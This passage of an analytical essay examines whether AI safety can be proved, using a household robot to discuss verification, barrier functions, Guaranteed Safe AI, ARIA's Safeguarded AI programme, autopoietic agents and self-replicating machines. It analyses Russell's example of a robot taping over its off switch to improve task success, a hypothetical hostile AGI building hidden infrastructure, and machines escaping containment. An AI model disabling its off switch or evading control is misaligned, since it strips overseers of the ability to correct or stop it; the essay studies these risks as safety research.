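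People judge an agent by the outcomes of its actions, so whoever writes its rules must work backwards, either from acceptable outcomes to the motor commands that produce them, or from unacceptable outcomes to the commands it must avoid. Both require a model of the world, and Jilk argues that no adequate model exists. Physics and chemistry are incomplete. Even where scientists know the laws, they can often predict only a short way ahead, because small differences in the starting conditions grow. A household robot also acts on people, and scientists can predict far less with psychology and sociology than with physics. Jilk concludes that validation would need a complete analytic model of the physical world, so absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible.

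Engineers can verify microprocessors without such a model because a chip's specification covers only its inputs and outputs. Jilk notes that this process did not ensure that people would use the chips to build only good AI. Robot makers could instead restrict what a robot can do, but Jilk argues that a heavily restricted agent is unlikely to be generally intelligent, and that without full knowledge of the consequences, nobody can say exactly which restrictions are enough.

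The demand for a complete model is too strong. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, moves chaotically, so nobody can predict where its tip will be in a minute. But the tip never gets farther from the pivot than the combined length of the rods, as long as they don't stretch or break. Factories rely on the same kind of limit when they bolt a robot arm to the floor and fence off everything it can reach. To prove something about an outcome, you need a model that is right about the quantities the outcome depends on, and sometimes there are only one or two of these. Jilk's argument is much stronger for outcomes without a simple bound, such as whether a child will trip next Tuesday over a box that a robot puts down today.

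### Proving intentions

Some designers make the proof easier by dividing the robot into layers and verifying only the layer that makes decisions. Jilk illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which a component inside the robot can output only G, for choosing a good action, or B, for choosing a bad one. Its developers write it to always output G, and they can easily prove that it does. The robot then has provably good intentions, but the proof doesn't cover what the rest of the machine does with that output.

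He finds a milder form of the same problem in a 2013 design by Fisher, Dennis and Webster. Its verified part handles abstract beliefs, goals and actions, while less structured programs handle perception and movement. In the household robot, the verified part might contain the rule "if a person is within reach, do not lift the kettle". Software can check that it follows this rule for every combination of its symbols. But a separate vision program detects whether anyone is within reach. If that program mistakes a child under a blanket for laundry, the robot can lift the kettle within reach of the child without breaking the rule.

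Jilk points out that even if a system with the rule "never kill a human" recognised humans perfectly, its designers would still have to define killing. Any list of methods and weapons will be incomplete, and an agent that gains from someone's death will find a method that isn't on it. If the designers instead forbid the agent to cause a death, they have to define "cause", which raises hard questions about risk and responsibility.

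A proof about the decision layer is still useful, because it removes one source of error and lets the makers concentrate on the others. They can measure how often the vision program fails. If it misses a nearby person in one frame in 10,000 and the robot checks ten frames a second, it will miss someone about 3.6 times in every hour it spends near people. Many of these misses will last a tenth of a second and do no harm. The child under the blanket is in more danger, because the blanket hides the child in every frame. Even with the proof, assurance about the whole robot can be no stronger than the evidence about its perception.

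### Tegmark's physics challenge

Even a complete physics would not determine which outcomes designers should aim for. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choosing a goal for a superintelligence may be harder than it looks, because the superintelligence may discover as it learns more about the world that its goal makes no sense. His example is an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance at first, until it completely understands human consciousness and finds that there are no souls.

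Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks only goals stated in physical quantities are certain to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. Quantum effects aside, a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not have a well-defined end of time, and an arrangement the AI achieved earlier would usually not last. Designers could instead give every possible arrangement a score. There are more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of these arrangements, and most contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience offers little help in scoring them.

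Some quantities do seem definable, such as the computing capacity of the universe or the fraction of its matter in the form of human bodies, but Tegmark finds none that people would want an AI to maximise. He also questions maximising consciousness, asking whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than 9 billion happy ones. Since human beings are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, he expects that a superintelligence with such a goal could achieve it more fully by eliminating them.

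This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI a single goal for the whole future of the universe, but it is less serious for someone who wants to limit what a household robot does. The rule "Never heat the bathwater above 38 degrees" is desirable and can be defined in physical terms, and a robot can follow it without ranking all possible universes. However, such limits don't cover everything that is good for a family, so a robot can obey all of them and still be bad for the family.

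A goal can also survive a change in physical theory without referring to particles. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe the world in terms of things like tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when their knowledge of the lower levels changes radically, just as they continued to love their children after physicists discovered quarks. Demski and Garrabrant would also like a theory of what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes, as it does for Tegmark's AI when it learns that there are no souls.

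### An agent inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant mainly study agents that are part of their own environment. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, and it can alter her. Because she is smaller than the world, she can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, resembles Alexei, while the household robot resembles Emmy.

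The usual way of reasoning under uncertainty is less reliable for an agent that is smaller than the world. A Bayesian reasoner gives each of a set of hypotheses a probability, then shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. Many theorems about such reasoners assume "realizability", meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. If none is, the reasoner's beliefs may never settle.

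Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the cat leaves the kitchen by the left door one time in four or that it does so three times in four. In fact the cat uses each door half the time, at random. Each exit triples the odds in favour of one hypothesis or the other. Whenever one door gets five exits ahead, the robot is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, and sooner or later it will be just as sure of the other. More data will not stop this switching, because neither hypothesis is right.

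Without realizability (the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses), a Bayesian reasoner's predictions will still be nearly as good, over time, as those of its best hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI also *acts* well all make this assumption. An embedded agent may also change what it is trying to describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then build the road to prove the map wrong.

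The robot's makers are also smaller than the world, so they can't write down a complete hypothesis about it either, but they may not need one. A theorem about a set *M* of possible environments covers the real house as long as the house is in *M*, and a very short description can define a very large set. For example, "the robot can always brake at 2 metres per second squared or more" is true of countless floors that may differ in other ways. Embedded agency is therefore a greater obstacle to an agent trying to learn the truth about its world than to a designer who needs only a reliable bound on part of it.

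But it does weaken the theorems about commands, which assume that signals come in only through the sensors and actions go out only through the governor. In a real kitchen, the governor is a circuit board a few centimetres from the steam. A child can pull out a cable, and the robot's own arm can reach the box that holds its controller. To turn a theorem about commands into one about movements, the makers must add assumptions about the governor's physical state.

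### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A bound on braking concerns one fixed property of the floor. Objects in a home also have uses, and new uses keep appearing. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list these uses in advance. They rely on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, something the environment offers an agent for good or ill. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab someone. An engine block can drive a car, serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners.

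They argue first that no list of uses can be complete, because uses depend on an agent's goals, its abilities and whatever else is available, all of which keep changing. Knowing one use also doesn't let an agent deduce another. The engine block works as a paperweight because it is heavy, but its weight doesn't show that it has hard corners. They then argue that a computer program can't improvise as living things do, because it can only form new combinations of concepts its programmers have defined. They conclude that true AGI is impossible for any algorithm, including one that controls a robot.

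Roli and colleagues' claim that a machine will never think of a use its makers left out is doubtful. A robot may represent the world as camera images and joint movements, with no list of uses. If it drops an engine block and happens to crack a coconut, it can learn to repeat the movement. Roli and colleagues allow that an algorithm can find whatever its starting concepts already imply, and sequences of joint movements imply a great deal. The makers would be wise to assume that the robot will discover uses nobody thought of. If the claim is right, the household robot becomes easier to predict, but the family will still think of new uses, such as riding the robot's tray as a sledge.

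A safety proof doesn't always need a list of every possibility, though. It can use a sound over-approximation, a description that includes every real possibility, even if it also includes many impossible ones. Roli and colleagues compare a computer program to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together only in fixed ways. If you add sticky tape and a cutter, they say, nobody can define the possibilities in advance. That is true of the shapes, but however people cut and tape the bricks, the result weighs no more than the original bricks and tape. If the only danger were overloading a shelf, someone could prove the shelf safe by showing that it can hold that total weight, without listing any designs.

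The same reasoning covers some of what the robot might do with a screwdriver. If the moving part of its arm and anything it holds have a combined mass of at most 4 kilograms and never move faster than 0.25 metres a second, their kinetic energy is at most ½ × 4 × 0.25², or 0.125 joules, whatever the held object is for. The makers must also count the energy that the robot stores by lifting things. A 1-kilogram pan that falls one metre releases about 9.8 joules, nearly eighty times as much.

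Other harms are harder to bound. A push of 50 newtons over a square centimetre of skin is harmless enough, but over a square millimetre, such as the tip of a screwdriver, the pressure is a hundred times greater. A rule that covers every object must assume the sharpest one, and a robot that pushes gently enough to be safe with any blade can't slice bread. Poisoning someone takes almost no force. The makers could forbid the robot to add anything to food that it hasn't identified as edible, which would cover every poison without naming them. This rule would also exclude some harmless ingredients, and it would again depend on the robot's perception. When the makers can't list the dangers, they can still prove safety by forbidding more, but this makes the robot less useful.

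### Stopping in time

Braking is a good example of what one can prove about a moving body. Suppose the robot approaches an obstacle at speed *v* and can slow down at a constant rate *a*. It takes a time *v*/*a* to stop, and its average speed while stopping is *v*/2, so it travels

*v*²/(2*a*).

A robot must start braking farther from an obstacle than its stopping distance, which is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, a kitchen robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. Its makers add a margin and certify it to start braking at 0.7 metres. The proof is correct, but it assumes that rate of braking. When someone washes the floor, the braking halves to 2 metres per second squared and the robot needs 1.0 metre to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

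The arithmetic was correct, but the world model did not include the wet floor. The makers can correct this by having the robot start to brake at more than 1.0 metre and proving the result for every floor that allows braking of at least 2 metres per second squared. They don't have to predict when anyone will wash the floor. But oil might reduce the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, and the robot would then need 4 metres to stop. As *a* approaches zero, the stopping distance grows without limit, so no fixed margin covers every floor. The makers therefore have to assume that the floor is not too slippery.

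Moving people make the calculation more demanding. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and a child runs towards it at 2 metres a second. On the wet floor the robot travels 0.2 metres before braking and 1.0 metre while braking, and in those 1.1 seconds the child covers another 2.2 metres. To be sure of stopping before they meet, the robot must react when the child is 3.4 metres away, and many kitchens are smaller than that. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second instead, about 0.8 metres is enough. Even then, the makers have proved only that the robot will be stationary when the child reaches it, and the child can still run into it.

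### Barrier functions and reachable states

Engineers generalise the braking rule with control barrier functions. Such a function, *h*, assigns a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings, and the state is safe while *h* is not negative. For an obstacle at distance *d*, a suitable choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

which is the space that would remain after an emergency stop. The robot may let this margin shrink, but only at a limited rate: at every moment, *h* must fall no faster than γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. It follows that *h* is always at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−γ*t*), which can become very small but never negative.

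This gives a simple rule for the motors. If the robot accelerates at a rate *u*, with negative values for braking, then *d* changes at the rate −*v*, and *h* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). The condition on *h* therefore becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

Let *v* be 2 metres a second, *a* be 2 metres per second squared and γ be 1 per second. At 3 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 2 and the limit on *u* is 0, so the robot may keep its speed but not increase it. At 2 metres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder. At 1 metre *h* is 0 and it must brake as hard as it can, which is just enough. (A real controller checks the rule only at intervals, so it needs a little extra space for the movement in between.)

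A small program can check every command from the robot's planner against this rule and replace any that breaks it with the nearest command that doesn't. The program works like Jilk's governor with a model of the robot's motion added, so the proof again holds whatever the planner learns. *h* reaches zero while the robot can still stop, whereas a governor that only forbade collisions would intervene too late.

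A good *h* is hard to find for a complicated machine. Reachability analysis is more mechanical. A computer calculates every state the robot could get into and checks that none is harmful. Suppose the robot's position is uncertain by 5 centimetres either way and its speed is between 1.8 and 2.0 metres a second. After a second, it must be between 1.75 and 2.05 metres ahead of its estimated starting point. If nothing stands in the path it could have covered by then, it can't have hit anything. Because the range widens with time, the analysis eventually reports collisions that could never happen. The computation required also grows very quickly with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, a wheeled base with four variables has 100 million combinations, while two arms with seven joints each have 10^56, because an angle and a speed for every joint make 28 variables.

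One response is to train a neural network to find the certificate. Ammann directs a British research programme and sets out its thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She expects that for systems such as a neural network controlling a power grid, writing a certificate by hand will often be hopeless but training one will be feasible. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it, so people need to trust only a small checking program.

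Some certificates also account for random events. In a simple version, the network gives every state a non-negative danger score. The score is 0.001 at the start and at least 1 in any harmful state, and whatever the robot does, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score. The probability that the robot ever reaches a harmful state is then at most 0.001, because if more than one run in a thousand ended with a score of at least 1, those runs alone would raise the average above its starting value. This bound holds only if the model's probabilities are correct.

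All these methods require the obstacle's position. The filter on the planner's commands gets its value for *d* from a sensor, and a laser rangefinder's beam may pass straight through a glass door. Barrier functions bring movement into the proof, but the proof still assumes that the robot's perception is accurate. Jilk's criticism of layered designs therefore still applies, though to less of the robot.

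### Guaranteed Safe AI

Several researchers want to extend such methods to the most powerful AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that AGI computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so safety requires control over those actions. They say people can gain this control by modelling physical, digital and social systems precisely, defining what no action may do, and requiring even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Nine years earlier, Tegmark had doubted that anyone could define a good final goal in physical terms. The plan avoids that problem because it only requires defining what an AI must not do.

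*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the work into three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. For the household robot, the world model would include floors, kettles and children, and the specification might limit the chance of a scald over ten years to one in a million. The robot could propose any plan that came with a proof that it met the specification.

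Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time thinking directly about the threats. He adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. A proof that treats the language model's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant, because rounding errors cause real faults.

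The objection about size matters less if the proof covers only a small filter or a single proposed action, as it does for braking. The objection about the world model is correct, but the assumption left to test can be simpler than the original safety claim. For example, "the floor allows braking of at least 2 metres per second squared" is much simpler to test than "the robot will not hit anyone". But if the makers measure the floors of 300 homes chosen at random and all of them pass, they can still be only 95% confident that no more than about 1% of homes would fail, and the theorem can't make them any surer than that about a new home. Alternatively, the robot could test its brakes gently whenever it enters a room, so that it measures the floor as it is then instead of relying on a guess about homes in general.

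Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the most detailed case against the programme. He argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that no engineered system in physical use comes with the kind of guarantee proposed. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that bugs in the program would not make it fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

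Dickson also thinks that the threats people fear most are too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines with proofs of safety. Dickson says that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. No one could measure the starting state for such a simulation either. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would need about a million times as much.

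A commenter on the essay calls this a straw man, pointing out that the proposals include a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that proving this doesn't require a simulated body. The reply is fair, but the narrower proof guarantees less. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous virus that isn't on it. Restricting it to sequences already known to be harmless would be safer, but would make it useless for much research. Makers of a robot that handles unfamiliar objects face the same choice as these biologists.

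In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that people can design systems to be provably safe instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. He also denied that physics is too incomplete for such proofs, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known theory covers everything in ordinary experience, up to energies about ten billion times those of chemical bonds. This also answers Goertzel's worry, quoted by Yampolskiy, that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A proof about how far a robot slides on a wet floor would still hold after a revision that left ordinary experience as it is.

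However, knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide a usable model of a kitchen. Another commenter points out that engineers rarely derive their models from quantum theory. They choose approximations for each application, fit them to measurements, and build with large margins to cover what the models leave out. For example, makers learn how slippery a floor is by testing it, so a theorem about the robot's stopping distance rests partly on test evidence, however advanced theorem proving becomes.

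Another objection in the same discussion was that it is hard to prove a program will not harm other systems. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that no sequence of innocent-looking messages from the program will ever trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, since the proof would need to cover every way in which the rest of the internet can fail. Omohundro replied that he aims to protect infrastructure by having designers specify a class of attackers and prove that these cannot, for example, steal a cryptographic key. When someone objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge. His designs for a safe final state require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest risk before that infrastructure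 exists. A proof about one machine cannot establish that every AI runs on it.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned three kinds of work: a common language for world models and proofs, AI that would help experts build models and train verifiable autonomous systems, and demonstrations in real settings where software controls physical processes. ARIA hoped that success would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposals against a specification.

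ARIA has since given up much of this. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning part. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million into the mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the projects it had already funded could finish. One of these builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

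Ammann published the new thesis in May 2026, and the programme will end in late 2027. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. She models this approach on HACMS, an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the software's resistance to intruders but not whether the helicopter could crash for other reasons. ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

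ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come faster, not because proofs about physical machines turned out to be impossible. Proofs are also easier there, because software runs in an environment that people built and can often copy exactly, whereas nobody can make an exact copy of a kitchen. The thesis still lists robots in human environments among possible applications. For physical systems, it describes a main controller, a monitor that checks whether observations still fit the world model, and a backup controller that can take over. In the household robot, the monitor would detect that the floor was wetter than the model allowed, and the backup would slow the robot down, provided that the monitor detected the problem before the robot needed to stop.

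## Agents that maintain themselves and may acquire ends of their own

All the household robot's goals derive from the original goal its makers gave it, even the goals that have since drifted from that original. A bacterium swims towards sugar, though nobody gave it that goal. Some biologists and philosophers think it has goals of its own because it must keep producing itself to exist. If a machine could resemble a bacterium in this way, it might acquire ends its makers never chose, and no method of choosing goals well would help.

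### Self-production and goals

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts, and those parts keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting apart, so neither lasts long without the other.

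Froese and Ziemke (2009) use this idea in *Enactive artificial intelligence* to explain where goals come from. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which traces thinking to the activity by which a living thing maintains itself. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they contrast an organism with a target-seeking torpedo. An organism stops existing if it stops maintaining itself, but the torpedo exists whether or not its feedback mechanism is running. Events can therefore be good or bad for the organism itself, whereas a hit or a miss matters only to whoever fired the torpedo.

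They make the same point with an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add the rule that it must stay on the left half, but whether it obeys would matter only to the experimenter. By this standard the household robot has no goals of its own either, since it can lie in a cupboard with a flat battery for a month and still be the same robot.

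Self-production alone provides a crude standard, by which anything that doesn't destroy the system is equally good. Froese and Ziemke therefore add "adaptivity", a term they take from Ezequiel Di Paolo. An adaptive system detects when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. Froese and Ziemke regard both properties as necessary for a purposeful view of the world, but don't claim that the two together are sufficient. They also admit that a precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and ask readers to judge the link by how coherent a theory it supports. The fourth premise therefore starts from a theory about organisms that its supporters do not present as proven.

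### What a designer can specify

Froese and Ziemke turn the two requirements into design principles. The system must generate its own identity, and it must actively regulate its interactions with the world in relation to a limit on what it can survive. To satisfy the first principle, engineers have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, instead of building it directly, and hope that it then behaves as they want. Froese and Ziemke call this "second-order emergence" and say that the designer must have "no direct influence at all" on the agent. That rules out writing the agent's program. It also rules out evolving one by artificial selection, because somebody has to specify roughly what to select.

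The nearest examples in 2009 were simulations. In one, by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, a cell on a two-dimensional grid continually repaired its own membrane, pieces of which could move, drop out and slip back in. When the researchers supplied more raw material on one side, the cell crept towards it, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the far side. Nobody had programmed it to look for food. Froese and Ziemke treat this as a minimal model of a system with its own goals, though they note that researchers disagree about whether a simulated self-producing system really is one. They knew of no artificial system that satisfied both principles.

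The simulation also shows how much a designer can still control. Ikegami and Suzuki did not choose the cell's direction, but they wrote every rule of its chemistry. If no rule lets a particle leave the grid, they can prove that the cell never leaves it, whatever the cell seeks. The makers of a real self-forming machine could not write the laws of chemistry, so they would have to prove containment relative to a world model that includes those laws and a strong container. That proof would not need an account of the machine's goals. It is harder to see how they could prove that the machine would be useful or kind, because those properties depend on the agent that forms.

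### Instructions to an autonomous machine

Froese and Ziemke want better scientific models of life and say little about safety. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, asks what would happen if engineers succeeded. Robots that work near people need a great deal of autonomy, partly because people are less predictable than objects. At first, the robots only choose the steps towards a goal that a person has set. In complicated surroundings that goal may become outdated, so engineers will want machines that develop their own rules of behaviour. Riegler argues that the goals of such machines will be completely independent of ours, so we will be unable to instruct them and they will be useless as servants.

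His main reason, which comes from Maturana, is that an instruction triggers a change in an autonomous system, but the system's own structure determines which change. That is also true of a thermostat. Turning the dial triggers a change that depends on how the thermostat is wired, and people can still control the room temperature because they know the wiring.

Riegler therefore needs his further claim that people can't work out the structure of a complicated system from its behaviour. He imagines a sealed box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs. Each of the 16 combinations of input and state could lead to any of the four outputs, which gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible boxes. An observer could hardly test them all. But the makers of a robot can read its original code and record its internal states. An observer could also limit the box's output without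 knowing which box it is. If output 4 is dangerous, a filter that blocks output 4 works for all 4.3 billion boxes.

Riegler also considers domestication, through which people learned to direct animals with goals of their own. Horses once roamed the steppe and now carry riders where they want to go. He takes this as a sign that instructing very autonomous machines may be possible, but adds that people have domesticated only 14 of 148 candidate mammal species. A suitable species must be cheap to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, stay calm and live in a hierarchy that a person can join. Zebras fail because of their temperament, and gazelles because they panic. Machines share no ancestry with people and might meet none of these conditions.

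The comparison with domestication is useful but too pessimistic in one respect. Robot makers can design for calmness and discard what they don't like, whereas early farmers had to take the species they found. But domestication has only ever provided evidence from testing. Horses still kick people after thousands of years of selection. By Riegler's standard, cats are not domesticated, because they do not obey commands. Families live with them anyway because a four-kilogram animal can't do much harm, but they would not be safe with something the size of a tiger that had the same character.

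### Agents, tools and the choice of goals

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a fully autonomous AI would have to be autopoietic, and that the only final goal of such an agent is its own existence. If someone asked it to fetch coffee, it would weigh the request against its own needs and might decline, so a goal that people assign would never be binding on it. Bruiger concludes that nobody should build AI agents, and recommends instead building tools for particular tasks, with a deliberately limited capacity to improve themselves, and systems that give advice when consulted.

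This view partly conflicts with the wider case against guarantees. If every true agent must have the same final goal, that goal does not change with experience. The premise that goals change and the premise that agents acquire ends of their own then apply to different kinds of machine, or to different levels of the same machine's goals. People would also know in advance what the agent ultimately wants, so they could make its survival depend on treating them well, for instance by keeping control of its spare parts. The agent would then have a reason to cooperate, but only until it could get parts elsewhere.

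The claim about existence also doesn't fully hold for the organisms that inspired it. The mother in the burning house risked her life to run back for her child. Bruiger accepts that people pursue goals that seem independent of survival, and sometimes contrary to it, but regards this as a partial detachment from survival, which still governs most of what they do. If evolution could detach human beings this far, a machine's ends might also become detached from its survival, and then nobody would know in advance what they were.

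Bruiger's position conflicts with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent's intelligence, however high or low, places almost no limit in principle on which final goal it can have. Bruiger calls the thesis "simply untrue" for genuine agents, and says that the goals of tools belong to their programmers.

Much of this conflict comes from the word "agent". The thesis is about which designs are possible. Suppose a program can estimate how many paperclips each plan open to it would produce, and can search for the plan that would produce the most. It can do this without valuing its own existence. A more capable version would make better estimates and search more plans, but it would still choose between them by the number of paperclips. Bruiger could refuse to call the program an agent, but that would not make it less dangerous. To refute the thesis, he would have to show that nobody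 can build such a program beyond a certain level of intelligence, and he doesn't try to.

Bruiger does find a missing step in a well-known argument by Stuart Russell. Russell reasons that a sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee will disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Bruiger replies that the machine needs a further instruction to let nothing obstruct its task, because a tool has no concept of its own existence and won't defend it unless told to.

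He is right that the behaviour has to come from somewhere, but it can come from an ordinary instruction, such as to always pick the plan with the best chance of success. Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves its switch alone, and 99% if it first tapes a cover over the switch. It will then cover the switch, even though its designers never mentioned survival.

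Bruiger's practical advice withstands this objection better than his theory does. A coffee machine has no arms, so it can't tape over anything. Its makers can list its few actions and prove limits on all of them, such as a maximum water temperature. He asks what advantage a general-purpose robot offers someone who only wants coffee, and there isn't much. But the family bought the robot because it also handles laundry, spills and whatever else happens. Separate tools would be easier to prove safe, but people would have to do the work that none of them covers. Bruiger also concedes that "the tricky part" comes when a tool's program is unknown, as with a neural network or a system that improves itself, and calling such a system a tool doesn't help its makers predict what it will do.

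### Whether software can have ends of its own

Johannes Jaeger, one of the three authors who argued that nobody can list an object's uses in advance, accepts the biological account of agency but draws the opposite conclusion about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms are not autopoietic and so cannot set goals. Somebody always supplies an algorithm's instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on. Even a large language model only carries out a very general task that people gave it, and Jaeger says it will never set goals of its own.

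Jaeger gives two further reasons. The first is that engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that any program runs on any computer, but in a cell the two are inseparable, because genes code for enzymes needed to read them. A program that worked this way would have to manufacture its own hardware to its own specifications, and he thinks existing materials are far from flexible enough. The second is that an algorithm works in a "small world" of well-defined data, while organisms live in a large one, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no clear definition.

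Jaeger grants that a program can emulate self-production. Computer scientists have long known of self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata, and some programs rewrite their own rules. But he thinks any such emulation remains incomplete, and that if true artificial general intelligence ever appears, it will come from a biological laboratory.

If Jaeger is right, the fourth premise is false of the household robot and of every other machine that runs on an ordinary computer. This would remove one obstacle to a guarantee, but not the others. The robot that locked the back door during the fire had only a derived goal, with no ends of its own in Jaeger's sense, and it still trapped the family. From outside, a derived goal that has lost its connection to its parent goal also looks very much like an end that nobody assigned, and the difference has no practical importance for someone trapped behind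 the door.

The contrast between small and large worlds is not reassuring either. Jaeger writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is ever hidden from it. That may be true of the numbers in the robot's memory, but the robot's cameras can't see the child under the blanket, and its arm moves in the same kitchen. If a program can't represent what it is missing, that is a reason to be more cautious about proofs.

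Jaeger holds that some behaviour of real living agents is unforeseeable "even in principle". If he is right, nobody could predict everything a machine grown in his biological laboratory would do, but some things about it could still be proved. For example, a microbiologist can't foresee how bacteria in a sealed flask will evolve, but can calculate that they will consume at most ten grams of sugar if that is all the flask contains.

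### Simple machines that feed and copy themselves

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Jaeger that agency comes from metabolism rather than intelligence, but finds this alarming. Bacteria had agency billions of years before anything could think. A machine might also acquire it while remaining far less intelligent than a person, and could do so before superintelligence is developed. Hossaini uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce, capture energy and use that energy to do the work of maintaining itself.

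Hossaini supports the possibility with examples of complex behaviour from simple parts. Bees can solve counting tasks by flying past the items in a set pattern, and researchers reproduced this ability in an artificial network of four neurons. In 1998 a crude robot with a small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by the limits of its sight and movement. Hossaini writes that if such a machine could also make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels and do widespread harm without any intelligence.

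That claim depends mostly on whether the condition after "if" holds. These examples show that simple machines can behave usefully, but none of the machines produces its own parts. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot that comes closer, EcoBot-II, which powers itself by feeding biomass to microbes in fuel cells. Its designers expressly excluded self-reproduction from their aims, and the robot stops when it runs out of food. Hossaini also asks whether agents of this kind might already have evolved on the internet, and answers that nobody knows.

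His remedies are more promising than his evidence, because they concern things people can measure. He proposes engineering standards that restrict machines from taking energy directly from their environment, energy audits to detect unexplained consumption, and containment plans modelled on epidemic control. If the household robot carries 500 watt-hours, uses at least 100 watts while active and cannot recharge itself, it can stay active for at most five hours per charge, whatever goals it has acquired. The limit fails if the robot can plug itself in, but a robot that can't is inconvenient for its owner.

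A similar calculation applies to reproduction. Suppose each machine makes an average of *R* copies of itself before someone destroys it. If *R* stays below 1, one escaped machine leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − *R*) machines, including itself, and the line dies out. That is 2 machines when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the population may grow until something else stops it. A public authority could aim to keep *R* low without knowing anything about the machines' goals, and would then have a probabilistic guarantee about their numbers. But the calculation assumes that *R* stays the same. If the copies differ, those better at avoiding destruction will leave more descendants, and *R* will rise.

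### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, two writers on AI risk, use this kind of selection to argue that lasting safety is impossible. They call the argument "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the physical material that machines are made of. The argument has roughly the following steps.

1. Some machinery becomes self-sufficient, so that it can power, repair and replace itself without people.
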